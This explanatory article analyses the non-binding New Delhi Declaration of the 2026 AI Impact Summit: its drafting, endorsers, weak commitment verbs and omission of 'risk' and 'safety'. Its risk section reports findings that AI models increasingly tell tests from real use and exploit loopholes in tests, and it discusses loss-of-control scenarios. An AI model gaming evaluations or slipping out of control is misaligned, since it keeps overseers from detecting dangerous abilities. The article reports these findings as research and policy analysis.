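# The New Delhi Declaration of the 2026 AI Impact Summit: Its Text and Its Endorsers

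## What is the New Delhi Declaration?

The New Delhi Declaration is the final statement of the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. It is a political text of fewer than a thousand words, excluding its list of names, in which governments express shared views on access to AI, skills, science, security and energy use. It is non-binding, meaning that it creates no obligation under international law. The text is dated 19 February 2026, the day the leaders met. India published it on 21 February with 88 endorsers, which are the states and international organisations on the official list. By the end of May, there were 92.

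The document goes by several names. Its full title, in the copy posted by the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026), is *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18 - 19, 2026)*. India's state broadcaster News On AIR, in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), called it the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, as did most of the press. The European Commission called it the Leaders' Declaration in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). The official text is on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The Belgrade copy has the same wording but lists slightly fewer endorsers, because governments kept joining after publication.

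Two other documents from the same week are easy to confuse with the New Delhi Declaration but are not part of it. One is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in which thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these pledges in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The other is a bilateral declaration that India and the United States released on 20 February. The news agency AFP mentioned it in *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026), a report carried by eNCA.

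### The summits before it

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series of AI summits. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists their hosts and dates. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and it produced the Bletchley Declaration. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and it produced the Seoul Declaration. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and it produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet.

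Each host has shaped the agenda differently, as the changing titles (Safety, Action, Impact) suggest. India, the first developing country to host, moved the emphasis from the dangers of the most advanced models to the spread and use of AI. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The declaration was the diplomatic product of a much larger event. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000 people, including delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. Most of the programme consisted of panels, research sessions, competitions and a trade exhibition, none of which affected the declaration's wording.

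### What it means to endorse

A summit declaration usually begins as a draft from the host. Other governments comment, the host revises, and each government then decides whether to endorse the result. Governments do not ratify a declaration, because ratification is the formal act, often with a parliament's consent, by which a state legally binds itself to a treaty. Singh and colleagues use the term loosely when they write that ten participants "ratified" the Seoul Declaration. "Signatory", which is common in press reports, also suggests a treaty. The New Delhi list is headed "Endorsing countries/international organizations".

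Documents from before the summit show how the European Union (EU), one of the endorsers, handled the declaration. The Austrian Parliament's public register of EU documents has an entry from 15 January 2026 on the *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* about a declaration for the summit. The Commission, the EU's executive, needed the member governments' approval before it could endorse anything in the EU's name. On 10 February, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union, where those governments meet, sent them a revised draft titled *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)*. The draft had the placeholders "A", "B" and "C" where the endorsers would later be listed.

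The EU used a light procedure to approve its endorsement. *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), the Austrian register's entry of 12 February, classes the matter as approval of "a non-binding instrument" and provides for a written procedure, in which governments reply in writing without debating the matter at a meeting. The next day, the Council of the European Union sent out a note (2026) with the same title and the text attached. On 20 February, the European Commission announced that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president, would endorse the declaration on the EU's behalf. This was five weeks after the register's first entry on the matter.

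The draft of 10 February differs from the published declaration only in minor spelling, grammar and punctuation, and in leaving the number of countries blank. During the summit, India was still working on the list of endorsers. IndiaAI, the government programme behind the event, had scheduled adoption for Friday 20 February in its *Agenda*. That day the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that publication would slip to Saturday. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said, according to eNCA. He had more than 70 names and hoped to pass 80. The text came out late on Saturday, as Nolan (2026) reported in the magazine *Fortune* in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

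An endorser therefore associates itself politically with the text but takes on no legal duty. If it ignores the declaration, other governments, journalists and campaigners can quote the text back at it, which may cause embarrassment. The declaration sets no deadlines or budget, requires no reports, and creates no body to monitor endorsers. AFP found no concrete commitments in it, in a story that Daily Sabah ran as *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

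### The ladder of verbs

Since such a text has no legal force, a reader has to judge how far governments have gone by looking at the verbs. Diplomats choose these with care, and a delegation that cannot accept a sentence will often accept it with a weaker verb. Suppose that five towns around a lake hold a meeting, and one of them presents a plan for a shared ferry. Their joint statement might contain any of these sentences, from the strongest to the weakest:

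- "We commit to running the ferry from June." This is a promise. If a town has not paid its share by June, it has gone back on its word.
- "We resolve to improve travel across the lake." The towns have settled on an aim together but left the means open.
- "We welcome the ferry plan." They approve of the plan, though none of them has agreed to join or pay.
- "We recognise the importance of good transport." They accept a general point, from which nothing follows about this particular ferry.
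- "We take note of the ferry plan." They acknowledge that the plan exists. Even a town that thinks the ferry a waste of money can live with this sentence.

The order is a convention with exceptions, because a verb's object matters as much as the verb. "We commit to further discussion of the ferry" is a promise to talk, and in practice it is worth less than warmly welcoming the plan itself.

The New Delhi Declaration mostly uses the two weakest levels of commitment language. "We take note" or "we also take note" occurs six times, and "we recognize" another six. "Resolve" and "welcome" do not occur at all. The strongest verb appears once, near the end, where the endorsers "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", but the object of that commitment is very vague. The preamble has one sentence about future action, which says the endorsers "will work to foster shared understanding"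 of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times.

Small differences between the declaration's weaker verbs can still be informative. In the part on energy and efficiency, the endorsers recognise that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" towards efficient AI systems. In the next sentence they only take note of a playbook on AI infrastructure, which the text describes as "a reference resource". The endorsers thus show some acceptance of the principles but not of the playbook.

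### Sutras, Chakras and the layout of the text

India organised the summit around two sets of themes with Sanskrit names, and the declaration uses both with little explanation. The three Sutras, which IndiaAI's *Background Note* for the summit defines as guiding principles or essential threads, are people, planet and progress. According to *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, "people" stands for human-centred AI that safeguards rights, "planet" for energy-efficient and climate-friendly AI, and "progress" for inclusive economic and technological advancement.

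The Chakras are seven narrower themes, which the *Background Note* describes as centres of focused energy and action. Each Chakra also had a working group, and according to the Press Information Bureau, more than 100 countries engaged with these groups before the summit. Official documents use the word "pillars" for the three Sutras in some places and for the seven Chakras in others, but the declaration itself uses it for the Chakras.

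The declaration's seven headed parts come from the seven Chakras, but in a different order and with two names changed. The table follows the declaration's order. The middle column gives the names the prime minister's office used in PMINDIA's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026), and the last column condenses the Press Information Bureau's descriptions.

| Heading in the declaration | Name of the Chakra | Aim |
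|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Democratizing AI Resources | Fair access to the basic resources for building AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Higher productivity and inclusive development |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | Science | Faster research and more collaboration between scientists |
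| Access for Social Empowerment | Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that is inclusive by design and represents diverse communities |
| Human Capital | Human Capital | Training, and fair transitions for workers |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources and supports climate resilience |

"Safe" became "Secure", and "Inclusion" became "Access". Both changes were already in the draft that EU governments received on 10 February, but Indian officials kept using the old names for the working groups.

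The declaration begins with a three-paragraph preamble, which opens with the summit's motto, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", then introduces the participants and lists the themes. Seven parts follow, each with two paragraphs. The first explains why the subject matters, and the second covers one or more projects or documents outside the declaration, such as a charter, an online platform, a network of research institutions or a set of principles. Most of the practical detail is in these outside sources, so the declaration is partly a list of references to other texts. The two-paragraph conclusion ends by looking forward to "concrete actions for the three Sutras", but the declaration does not state what the Sutras are. The list of endorsers comes last, with the countries in alphabetical order followed by the two international organisations.

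### Why the dates differ

The summit is usually dated 16 to 20 February 2026, the five days of the programme that the Press Information Bureau set out in *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Some sources extend it to 21 February, mainly because of the exhibition. The news agency IANS reported in *India AI Expo Summit to remain closed on Feb 19* (2026) that the organisers closed the exhibition to the public on the 19th, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi came to open the summit, and added a day on Saturday the 21st.

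The "February 18 - 19" in the declaration's title most likely refers to the leaders' part of the week. Modi was to welcome the visiting leaders on the evening of the 18th, according to PMINDIA, and the opening ceremony and the leaders' plenary followed on the 19th. The early *Background Note* and some of the EU's papers give another pair of dates, 19 and 20 February.

The date in the text, 19 February, is the day the leaders were due to meet, and it was already in the draft of 10 February. It is not the date the last government agreed, because Vaishnaw was still collecting names on the 20th.

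## What does it commit its endorsers to on access and development?

On access to AI and its use for development, the declaration commits its endorsers to almost nothing that an outsider could check. In the official text, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments make promises about their own conduct only twice, in the preamble and in the conclusion. In between, the parts on AI resources, growth, science, social empowerment, skills and energy mostly consist of a paragraph of general claims about AI, followed by one in which the endorsers take note of a project that exists elsewhere.

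Some press accounts made the declaration sound firmer than it is. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported that participants committed to advance "shared global priorities in AI governance" and to translate "vision into action". In the official text, the endorsers acknowledge that the summit will help to advance shared priorities and look forward to cooperation on concrete actions, and the word "governance" does not appear. Outlook India's *New Delhi Declaration Marks Historic Global Push For Collaborative AI* (2026) called the declaration a treaty and, a few lines later, a "non-binding agreement".

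### The preamble and national sovereignty

The preamble begins with the belief that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" but does not specify who should share what with whom. The endorsers then call for more international cooperation and say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. Because the aim is understanding, a government can meet this commitment through discussion alone.

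The declaration narrows the sentence further by saying that the work is to happen "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives", which would reassure governments that did not want the summit to compete with the United Nations. *How India's AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the EU had this concern and saw India's proposed structures as largely duplicating the UN's.

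The other condition is "while respecting national sovereignty". In ordinary diplomatic usage, this means that each state runs its own affairs, so shared understanding will not lead to outside supervision. A government that censors chatbots can therefore endorse the sentence as easily as one that does not.

In debates about AI, however, many governments use "sovereignty" to mean the ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026), an opinion piece from the European think tank Open Future, concerns states that want this independence but do not control chip supply chains, large cloud platforms or the leading AI laboratories. The declaration does not help them gain it, since respect for sovereignty protects the countries where the suppliers are based as much as the countries that depend on them. Open Future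 notes that the word "power" appears in the declaration only as part of "empowerment". At the summit, the White House's representative, Michael Kratsios, presented AI sovereignty as compatible with deep integration into American-led technology, and nothing in the preamble conflicts with that view.

### Access to AI resources

"Democratizing AI Resources" has the clause that matters most to poorer countries. It first calls digital infrastructure and affordable internet connections "prerequisites" for using AI. The endorsers then "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", which they call critical if all countries are to develop, adopt and deploy AI for their citizens.

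The words "all countries" and "develop" are probably the most useful to a poorer state. Endorsers accept that every country may want to make AI as well as use AI made elsewhere. A government that thought poor countries should only buy finished products would have had reason to object.

The clause is much vaguer about means. "Enhancing" has no subject, so no one in particular is responsible for making AI cheaper. "AI resources" is undefined, and the declaration mentions neither compute, the processing power that AI needs, nor data. The host had more precise words available. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of advanced AI, Vaishnaw, the IT minister, called "fair access to compute and data" essential. Compute is often the costliest item, and *AI Summitry*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that speaker after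 speaker at the summit stressed affordable access to it.

The endorsers "take note of" a charter on spreading AI. The text introduces this with "To this effect", which suggests a remedy, but taking note of the charter does not provide one. On 7 September 2001, the UN General Assembly reiterated in decision 55/488, *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, that these are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The decision governs UN documents, not summit declarations, but the same foreign ministries draft both and are unlikely to expect the words to mean more in New Delhi.

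The declaration describes the charter as promoting access "while respecting national laws", which would include laws that restrict exports of advanced chips. A government with such laws can therefore endorse this part without changing them. Doing nothing about access is also consistent with it.

### Growth and open source

The part on growth opens with a flat assertion, without a "we", that wide adoption of AI has "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* quoted this sentence to show that the declaration is about sharing the benefits of AI widely. But the sentence is about adoption, which is not quite the same, because a country could use a foreign AI service in every school and office while most of the profit went abroad.

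Next comes the only mention of open source, meaning software whose code anyone may inspect, change and reuse. The text has "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" among the things that "can contribute" to systems that people can scale up, copy and adapt. Supporters of open source get a favourable mention in a document that both the United States and China endorsed. They get little else, because of four choices of wording:

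- The noun is "applications", not "models". An application can be open source and still depend on a closed model that its owner may withdraw or reprice.
- "Other accessible AI approaches" puts cheap access to a company's private system on the same footing.
- "Where appropriate" leaves the decision to whoever is deciding, since the text has no test of appropriateness and no judge.
- "Can contribute" describes a possibility, which remains true even if no government does anything about it.

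A state can therefore comply with this part whether it requires open-source software in public offices or forbids the release of powerful models. Vaishnaw's foreword was again more direct, listing "responsible openness" of AI models as essential. At the end of the part, the endorsers take note of a collection of AI use cases, but they don't have to contribute to it or consult it.

### Science and social empowerment

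In the part on science, the endorsers recognise that removing "structural barriers" to research infrastructure, and making more of it available, can promote the use of AI in research. This is a claim about cause and effect, and it does not commit them to doing either. The text also does not name the barriers. They might be the price of processors, visa rules for visiting scientists or export restrictions, and governments that disagree about which of these matter can all accept the sentence.

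The endorsers then take note of a network intended to pool research capabilities "among participating institutions", so any benefit would go to the universities and laboratories that join, not to the endorsing states themselves. No endorser has to make its institutions join or give outsiders time on its computers.

Under "Access for Social Empowerment", the endorsers claim that AI can "uplift all sections of society" by giving individuals access to knowledge, services and opportunities. They recognise the importance of collaborations that would help people adopt AI for this purpose. They also take note "of the development of" a platform for exchanging lessons, so the platform is still being developed, and it does not yet have a name.

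This part of the declaration singles out no section of society. Indian officials had described the corresponding Chakra as one about inclusion and the representation of diverse communities, but the text has nothing specific on women, disabled people or speakers of less common languages. It mentions "cross-border AI solutions" among the things individuals might gain access to, which suits countries that export AI services. A government that blocks foreign services could still cite the preamble's language on respecting sovereignty. Endorsers can comply with this part without starting a programme or opening an existing one to a neglected group.

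### Skills

The part on human capital is the closest the declaration comes to a policy programme. It says that realising the promise of AI "requires" people with relevant skills, and it lists ways to develop those skills, including education, vocational training, public awareness and the training of public officials. Although "requires" sounds strong, here it states a condition for realising that promise and does not oblige endorsers to meet it.

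In the declaration's next paragraph, the endorsers take note of a set of principles on reskilling and a playbook on workforce development, while "encouraging" international collaboration on training. Most governments already have digital education programmes that would fit the list, and the endorsers do not call for these to grow or to reach a certain number of people. They also do not mention workers who lose their jobs to AI, although the official description of this Chakra included fair transitions for workers. "Reskilling" implies that some jobs will change or disappear, but the endorsers do not address who should pay for the retraining or what people should live on during it.

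### Energy efficiency

In the part on resilience and efficiency, the endorsers acknowledge the "growing demands of AI on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources". This is one of the few places outside the security part where they acknowledge a drawback of AI. They respond by underscoring the importance of energy-efficient systems, which is more emphatic than "recognising" it but no more binding.

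The choice of efficiency as the remedy is important, because efficiency is a ratio. It measures how much energy a system uses for a given amount of work, whereas the strain on power grids depends on the total:

total energy = energy per task × number of tasks

If efficiency doubles, halving the energy per task, but people triple the number of tasks, total energy use still rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). The declaration evidently aims for many more tasks, since its next sentence anticipates affordable systems that may "expand access to AI" and speed up local innovation.

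An endorser can therefore satisfy this part while its data centres use more electricity every year. The declaration does not require it to measure their consumption, publish the figures or choose cleaner power, and does not mention climate or emissions. It also does not discourage projects such as the gigawatt-scale computing capacity that Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, announced during the summit week, according to Open Future.

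The endorsers say that the voluntary principles on efficiency "would guide us", which goes a little further than the wording elsewhere. The reskilling principles and the workforce playbook "would support participants", which is an offer of help, whereas guidance is supposed to influence what the endorsers do. But because the efficiency principles are voluntary, a government is free to set them aside.

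### Counting the verbs

Across the whole declaration, the endorsers are the subject of eighteen main verbs, not counting "gathered", which only records the meeting. Two thirds of these verbs are "recognize" or "take note". The table leaves out participles such as "noting" and "recognizing", which introduce background.

| Expression | Whole text | Without the security part |
|---|---|---|
| "we recognize" | 6 | 4 |
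| "we take note of", "we also take note of" | 6 | 6 |
| "we believe", "we underscore", "we acknowledge" | 1 each | 1 each |
| "we will work to" | 1 | 1 |
| "we remain committed to" | 1 | 1 |
| "look forward to" | 1 | 1 |
| "shall", "must", "should", "agree" | 0 | 0 |
| "voluntary" | 10 | 7 |
| "non-binding" | 3 | 2 |

The declaration labels every initiative it names "voluntary" except the two playbooks, which are reference works. In most cases, endorsing governments only take note of an initiative without joining it, and any they join later would still be voluntary. The predictions about what AI will achieve are also cautious, with "can", "could", "may" and "would" occurring twelve times in total.

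The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the draft that member governments received on 10 February, already contained all these verbs and qualifiers, so any softening happened before then. The draft was labelled "revised", and Bertuzzi reported that the EU had at first been uneasy about "implied commitments". The draft also contained the phrase "we will work to fostering shared understanding". One guess is that an editor softened a verb such as "commit" to "work" and forgot to adjust the rest, but a typing mistake would explain the error equally well.

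### Could an endorser break its word?

In the declaration, "non-binding" describes the charter, a security platform and some unspecified guidelines in the conclusion, but never the declaration itself. *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), a summary from the civil-society project CADE, says the declaration is "described as voluntary and non-binding", which is right about its status but not its wording.

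The lack of a disclaimer does not make the text binding. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is working on how to distinguish binding from non-binding agreements, and Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented its first five draft conclusions in June. Under these, whether a text is binding depends on whether the participants intended to create legal obligations. An explicit disclaimer is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not, and where there is none, lawyers weigh the other evidence as a whole. Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, added that the absence of a disclaimer does not by itself justify treating a text as binding.

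The other evidence all indicates that the declaration is non-binding. In the presentation *‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*, the British treaty lawyer Hill (2024) set typical treaty wording beside its non-binding equivalents. Treaties have "parties" who "agree" and "shall" act, and they enter into force. The declaration refers to "participants", does not use "agree" or "shall", and does not provide for entry into force. The Council of the European Union also handled it as a non-binding instrument.

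That leaves the political question of whether an endorser could break a promise in the ordinary sense. An endorser could do so only if an observer could tell what a breach would look like. One of the non-binding memorandums that Hill quoted clearly meets this condition, because its participants "intend to meet within the next sixty days" to draw up an action plan, and after sixty days anyone can check whether they have met.

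The preamble's "we will work to foster shared understanding" is much harder to break, because it sets no minimum amount of work and no deadline. Sending an official to one conference would count. Perhaps a government that permanently withdrew from all international discussion of AI would be in breach. The verb "will" is fairly strong, though. Hill listed it as the non-binding counterpart of "shall", but the U.S. State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advised American negotiators to avoid it, because in US practice it does not rule out a binding commitment.

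The conclusion's "we remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations for realizing the benefits of AI" is weaker still, despite containing the strongest verb in the text. "Remain" implies that the commitment already existed, so the endorsers add nothing to it. The aspirations are undefined, and almost any national AI strategy would advance them. Only something like a complete ban on AI would clearly conflict with the sentence. In the rest of it, the endorsers only "look forward to" cooperation on concrete actions, so they would break no promise if that cooperation never happened. CADE nonetheless summarised this ending as a commitment to "implementation of shared objectives".

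### What the text leaves out

The declaration has no budget, deadlines, reporting duties, numerical targets or secretariat. It does not set a date for reviewing progress or mention the next summit.

Governments often put specific plans into non-binding texts, so the declaration's non-binding form does not explain these gaps. Another of Hill's examples is a memorandum in which the United States "intends to support" the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia in developing a supply chain for electric-vehicle batteries. The memorandum creates no legal duty, but it specifies who is supposed to help whom, and with what, which no sentence in the declaration does.

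The large investment plans in New Delhi that week came from companies. Open Future listed plans by Reliance to invest around $110 billion over several years and by the Adani Group to spend about $100 billion on data centres, while Microsoft expected to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. Nolan judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The declaration refers to none of these sums and does not specify how much of the resulting capacity should be open to poorer countries or at what price.

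### A worked example: one low-income country

Suppose a low-income country has endorsed the declaration. At the time of the summit, the World Bank defined low-income countries as those with a gross national income of $1,135 or less per person in 2024. The country's health ministry wants to adapt a language model so that nurses in rural clinics can ask it questions in the main local language. The ministry cannot afford the computing time, so it asks another endorser, a rich country where several cloud companies are based, for a grant or a discount.

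The rich government has recognised the importance of affordable access to AI resources for all countries. The clause covers developing AI as well as adopting it, so it includes adapting a model. If the rich government replies that access to AI in poor countries is none of its business, the ministry can embarrass it by quoting the clause. The ministry could also cite the clause in an application to a development bank. Its diplomats could propose the same words in the next negotiation on AI, where the rich government would find it awkward to reject language it had already accepted.

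The clause does not entitle the ministry to the computing time itself. The rich government can answer, without contradicting itself, that it recognises the importance of access and that its companies set their own prices. The clause does not define an affordable price or name an office to hear complaints. It also does not give poor countries priority, and the terms "low-income", "developing countries" and "Global South" appear nowhere in the declaration. The rich government could even use the opening sentence, which calls internet connections a "prerequisite", to suggest discussing rural broadband first.

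Endorsing also gave the poor country no stronger claim. The clause refers to "all countries", so a neighbour that had not endorsed the declaration could quote it to the rich government just as well.

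## What does it say about the risks of AI?

The declaration has very little on the risks of AI and does not contain the word "risk". The subject comes up only indirectly, in a three-sentence section of about 100 words headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, the endorsers recognise the importance of security in AI systems but do not describe any danger that would make it necessary.

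### "Secure and Trusted AI", phrase by phrase

The part opens by calling secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational" to public trust and to getting the most social and economic benefit from the technology. In technical use, a "robust" system keeps working properly in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The opening sentence doesn't give protecting people from injury or loss as a separate reason for wanting such systems, though a generous reader could count it as a social benefit.

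The second sentence, which has most of the substance, begins with the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It uses the neutral word "aspects" where "risks" or "threats" would be usual, and "potential" leaves open whether any such aspects exist. The declaration uses "potential" five times, and the other four refer to the good that AI could do.

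The endorsers then recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", among other things. Under such measures, companies decide which precautions to take and may later drop them. The text does not address what should happen if a company takes none. It also does not rule out laws, which helps explain how the EU could endorse it despite having a binding AI Act.

The declaration comes closest to regulation with the phrase "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". A policy framework can be a law with fines or a non-binding strategy paper. Governments that disagree about regulation could also cite the same phrase accurately. One that wants to make companies test powerful models before release could argue that testing serves the public interest, while another that thinks such a rule would drive companies abroad could argue that it would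 not enable innovation.

The sentence ends with "throughout the AI's lifecycle", probably the most useful phrase for a government that favours precaution. The lifecycle includes design and training, so the public interest is supposed to count before a product is released. In the third sentence, the endorsers recognise the development of the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing technical tools.

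### How security differs from safety

Security means protecting a system against attack and misuse, while safety means the system does not cause harm, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

If a hacker steals patients' records from a chatbot that advises nurses on doses, or plants hidden instructions that make it recommend the wrong drug, that is a security failure. If the chatbot misreads a decimal point and recommends ten times the right dose, that is a safety failure, which encryption would not have prevented. Security and safety overlap when a company stops its model from helping someone make a weapon, since this prevents both misuse and harm.

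Governments had been moving from "safety" to "security" for a year. Singh and colleagues point out that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. In June 2025, the United States turned its safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which prioritizes national security. Singh and colleagues say India broadened the summits' focus on safety to include security. That description is generous, because the declaration replaces safety with security.

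The Indian working group on the subject kept "Safe" in its name, and according to Singh and colleagues it proposed an "AI Safety Commons". The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" instead. Singh and colleagues write that India did not push to include safety in the text, but do not explain why.

### The missing vocabulary

Seven terms common in AI policy do not appear in the official text. The table lists each with the closest wording that does.

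| Missing term | Nearest wording | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| risk | "potential security aspects" | The idea that something could go wrong |
| safety | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | Harm without an attacker, except where robustness covers it |
| harm | "promoting the public interest" | Any reference to the people affected |
| frontier | none | Special attention to the most capable models |
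| human rights | "for the benefit of their citizens" | Claims that people can make against their own government |
| transparency | "enhancing public awareness of AI capabilities" | Disclosure by companies and public bodies |
| accountability | none | Someone who has to answer for the results |

The declaration does not define "trustworthy". Governments often define trustworthy AI as safe, transparent and accountable, so an endorser could reply that the word covers much of this list. The Indian government's own description of this Chakra had included transparency and accountability.

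Some press reports credited the declaration with content it does not contain. Nolan included "ethical safeguards and transparency" among its ambitions, but neither is in the text. *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, described a cautious tone on risks ranging "from misinformation and surveillance" to new pathogens, none of which the declaration mentions.

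### What governments knew at the time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February shortly before the summit, gave governments a detailed account of the risks. Governments at the Bletchley summit had asked for such a report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and over 100 experts contributed. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and sorts the risks into three groups.

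The first is malicious use. Criminals were using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, although nobody had good figures on how often. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using AI in their operations. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

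The second group is malfunctions, which include invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. They also include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving at relevant tasks, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

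The third group, systemic risks, comes from the widespread use of AI. The report found no effect on total employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. It also found early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its output without enough scrutiny. The declaration treats public trust as a goal, but this last finding suggests that people can also trust AI too much.

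The report also gives a reason to be cautious about regulating. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. "Deepening our understanding" is a reasonable response to the first risk, but the declaration has nothing comparable for the second, such as a duty to report incidents or a plan for what to do if the evidence worsens.

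The declaration does not mention the report. The omission is odd because 27 of the 29 countries that the report lists as having nominated experts to its advisory panel endorsed the declaration, including India, China and Britain. (The United States, also an endorser, is not among the 29.) Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in a foreword that the summit would showcase the report. The report makes no policy recommendations, so taking note of it would not have committed the endorsers to any policy.

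In his own foreword, Vaishnaw called safety and security "critical priorities" and described the world's frameworks for managing risk as "still immature". He singled out three practical methods: evaluating models, setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises a specific precaution if its model crosses a threshold. The declaration includes none of these, although the Trusted AI Commons is meant to include benchmarks, which are standard tests for models.

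### The critics

AFP reported in Khaleej Times that critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public. The main critic was Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a US research group, who called the text "another round of generic voluntary promises". She also argued that the breadth of support, especially the American endorsement, revealed an agenda that was "AI-industry approved, not one that meaningfully protects the public".

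The first remark is hard to dispute. The second draws too strong a conclusion from the list of endorsers. Many governments can endorse a vague text for different reasons, and the EU and China, which both regulate AI, also endorsed this one. The wording is better evidence for her view, because "industry-led" is the only indication in the security part of who should take the lead.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, told Nolan that child safety, national security and loss of control had come up in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but had not reached the official outcome. None of the three is in the declaration. IndiaAI's *Outcome Resources* lists a separate document on child safety among the summit's results, but the declaration does not refer to it.

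Human rights groups also object to what governments themselves do with AI. In *Global/India* (2026), Amnesty International complained that AI summits had "failed to advance the necessary regulations for a digitally safe future". JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) lists the practices Amnesty had in mind, including predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare administration. Better security does little to address these objections, because a police force can protect its face-recognition system from hackers and still use it to track peaceful protesters.

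Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, wrote that the justice and rights agenda "was left to civil society", which had little space at the official event. Because the group is from a region that the summit was supposed to bring in, its criticism is some evidence against the argument that rich countries impose concern about rights on poorer ones.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent AI safety campaigner, was milder. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that governments should build binding law on them. Nolan quotes a similar remark from him about the companies' pledges, so it is unclear how much of this limited praise was for the declaration.

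### The case for the declaration's approach

Answering for the government on the day the text came out, Vaishnaw told reporters that "safety and trust are at the centre", according to Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*. At the opening of the summit he had called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks", as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported. His claim is fair for trust, which appears in one of the seven headings and in the preamble, but less so for safety, which his speeches stressed more than the text does.

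A better defence is that, for poorer countries, the most immediate harm may be missing out on the better diagnosis or teaching that AI could bring. The *International AI Safety Report* found that over half the population used AI in some countries, while the rate was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Bean, in *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, attributes the summit's focus partly to India's wish to keep the digital divide from becoming an AI divide. Singh and colleagues argue that development is a legitimate basis for international cooperation on AI and should not have to wait until safety questions are settled.

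Shared tools could also make AI systems safer in places that cannot afford to build their own tests. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, makes this point with the example of Nigeria or Tanzania using common benchmarks to check whether an AI system is fair before the government buys it.

These are good reasons to put access first, but they don't explain why the text leaves out harm. Poorer countries face harms of their own, such as models that give bad medical advice in local languages or welfare software that wrongly cuts off a family's payments. The declaration doesn't name these harms, although it could have done so and kept its focus on development.

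Officials from poorer countries were interested in safety too. The summit had a track on international AI safety coordination. Its closing session, summarised in Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026), was about how developing economies could shape safety standards together. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a network for safety research suited to the developing world.

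### Do the companies' commitments fill the gap?

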